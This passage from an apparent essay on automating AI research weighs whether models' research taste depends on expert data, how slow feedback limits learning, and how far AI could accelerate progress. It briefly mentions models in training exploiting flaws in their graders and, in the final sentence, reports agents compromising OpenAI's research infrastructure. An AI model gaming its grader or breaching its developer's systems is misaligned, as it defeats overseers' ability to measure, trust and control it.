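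Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that taste may instead have improved as a by-product of general capability, and that companies may not yet be training for it directly. The compute multiplier does follow the capabilities index closely, and nobody could have trained on TasteVal's unpublished tasks. General capability also seems to help a model learn from records, since Wen and colleagues' training helped GPT-4.1 far more than the older GPT-3.5.

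But the link between capability and taste changed in December 2025. Until then, the multiplier had doubled only once for every 15.7 points of capability. Since then, the same gain in capability has brought more than three times as many doublings, so general capability can't be the whole explanation. Models may have crossed a threshold at which they could keep track of a long series of experiments. Companies may also have started training them on research work.

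Outsiders can't tell which, because companies keep their training data secret. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an Anthropic researcher says Claude Mythos has better research taste than any earlier model, though perhaps not as good as the average Anthropic researcher's. He would not say what goes into building a system with taste.

If AI models' experimental taste has been improving as a by-product of other training, expert data would matter less for forecasts, at least for that kind of taste. Progress could also speed up, since companies that began training taste directly might improve it faster than they have so far. If expert data matters more, companies with large private records of experiments will have an advantage that competitors can't remove just by buying GPUs.

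### Slow feedback

Feedback that takes a long time to arrive slows learning, even if it is free and perfectly accurate. The table compares how many times a year a researcher could act, wait for feedback and then use it. The waits for the training run and the citation count are illustrative.

| Feedback | Wait | Rounds in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a finished TasteVal submission | under 10 minutes | more than 52,000 |
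| A whole TasteVal experiment | about 100 minutes | about 5,300 |
| A large training run | 3 months | 4 |
| A citation count | 2 years | 0.5 |

Running projects in parallel produces more feedback but doesn't make it arrive sooner. A company that starts 1,000 two-year projects today will have 1,000 results in two years, but it can't use any of those results to choose the other projects. This is why Jaffe and Sherburn distinguish a longer run, which allows more rounds of learning, from a larger cluster, which allows more experiments in each round.

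The delay matters more when progress is fast. If taste doubled every three months, it would double eight times in the two years it takes to get a citation count, and the current model would then have 256 times the taste of the one that proposed the idea. The count might still help a developer learn which topics succeed, but it would be of little use for finding the current model's mistakes.

Developers can avoid the wait by using old records. Tong and colleagues could build all their training pairs at once because the citations had already accumulated. But old records can't cover methods that nobody has tried. Gong and colleagues also found that a model trained on older management papers was worse at judging recent ones.

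A quick, small experiment can also replace a slow, large one, though with some loss of accuracy. Anthropic acknowledges that the method its agents developed for training a strong model with a weak teacher did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A developer still has to run some large experiments to find out when small ones mislead.

The AI Futures Model originally left out one such delay, the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits fully from a better algorithm. The simulation has included it since August 2026, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another of its developers, also gives a 25% chance that other bottlenecks would make it take at least six months to get from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at almost everything.

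### Who chooses the research today?

The early 2026 METR assessment that Kanke cites found no evidence that agents set research agendas or budgets at four leading AI companies. Agents may not have been good enough to make these decisions, or the companies may have wanted people to keep making them. The assessment also predates Claude Opus 5.5.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar division of work. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But people still set priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release systems.

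High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. That is weak evidence about how much the agents influence decisions, because a recommendation can be one sentence long while the code to carry it out runs to thousands of lines. It is more useful to know that researchers stepped in at least once on more than half of the successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Experts were therefore still supplying judgment after they had chosen the task.

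### If models keep needing experts

Progress could still speed up considerably. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* warns of massive increases in the rate of AI progress if AI handled all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction. Anthropic thinks AI development is probably heading towards this arrangement, in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more.

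The remaining human work would limit the gain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as many tasks that depend on one another. If only people can do a share h of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour on the rest can raise research output to at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{h}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times what the same people would produce without AI. Here σ measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. Tadepalli uses 0.61. At zero, extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another at all.

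| Share of tasks only people can do | Limit if σ = 0 | Limit if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 20% | 5 times | 62 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 366 times |

These limits apply to research output. AI progress would rise by less, because researchers duplicate one another's work and experiments need computing power, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress, while an Anthropic estimate implies about 40 times.

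Tadepalli shows that acceleration in AI progress can sustain itself even if the human share of research never reaches zero, provided that the share falls fast enough and automated research also becomes more efficient. If frontier judgment always had to come from people, the share would stop falling, and with a fixed number of researchers the acceleration would then fade.

More copies of a mediocre model might not solve this problem. Tadepalli criticises standard growth models for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A company short of expert judgment would gain more from protecting its best researchers' time than from running more agents. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with AI, already produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue.

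### If models need experts only at the start

In this case, experts would supply an initial set of judgments, and models would then improve through experiments and AI feedback. DeepSeekMath-V2 is a precedent, since automatic checks replaced human labelling of proofs in its last two rounds of training.

Scarcity would then delay progress without slowing it afterward. If everything else had to wait while 50 qualified people made 720,000 comparisons, the company would be delayed by one to seven years, depending on how carefully they judged each pair. Seven years is longer than the period covered by the median forecasts above.

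Experts might also have to provide their judgment more than once. Thomas Bloom could select Paul Erdős's problems once because their statements don't change. In AI research, a good experiment on this year's models may be pointless on next year's, and a model in training may find new ways to exploit flaws in its grader. Experts would have to keep checking samples, as Goel and colleagues did with research plans, and the results might arrive too slowly for a model that improves every few months.

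### If models don't need experts

The pace would then depend mainly on computing power and on how long experiments take. The calculation of TasteVal's effect on the AI Futures Model is closest to this case, because it assumes that every part of taste keeps improving.

Self-sustaining acceleration would still not be certain. It occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which hold computing power and the number of researchers fixed. The tighter limit is usually how quickly AI gets more research done per unit of computing power, rather than how quickly it learns to do new tasks. A company could have models with excellent judgment and still be unable to run enough of them.

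People could also choose to slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, but companies sometimes go slower. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its safeguards after agents compromised its research infrastructure.
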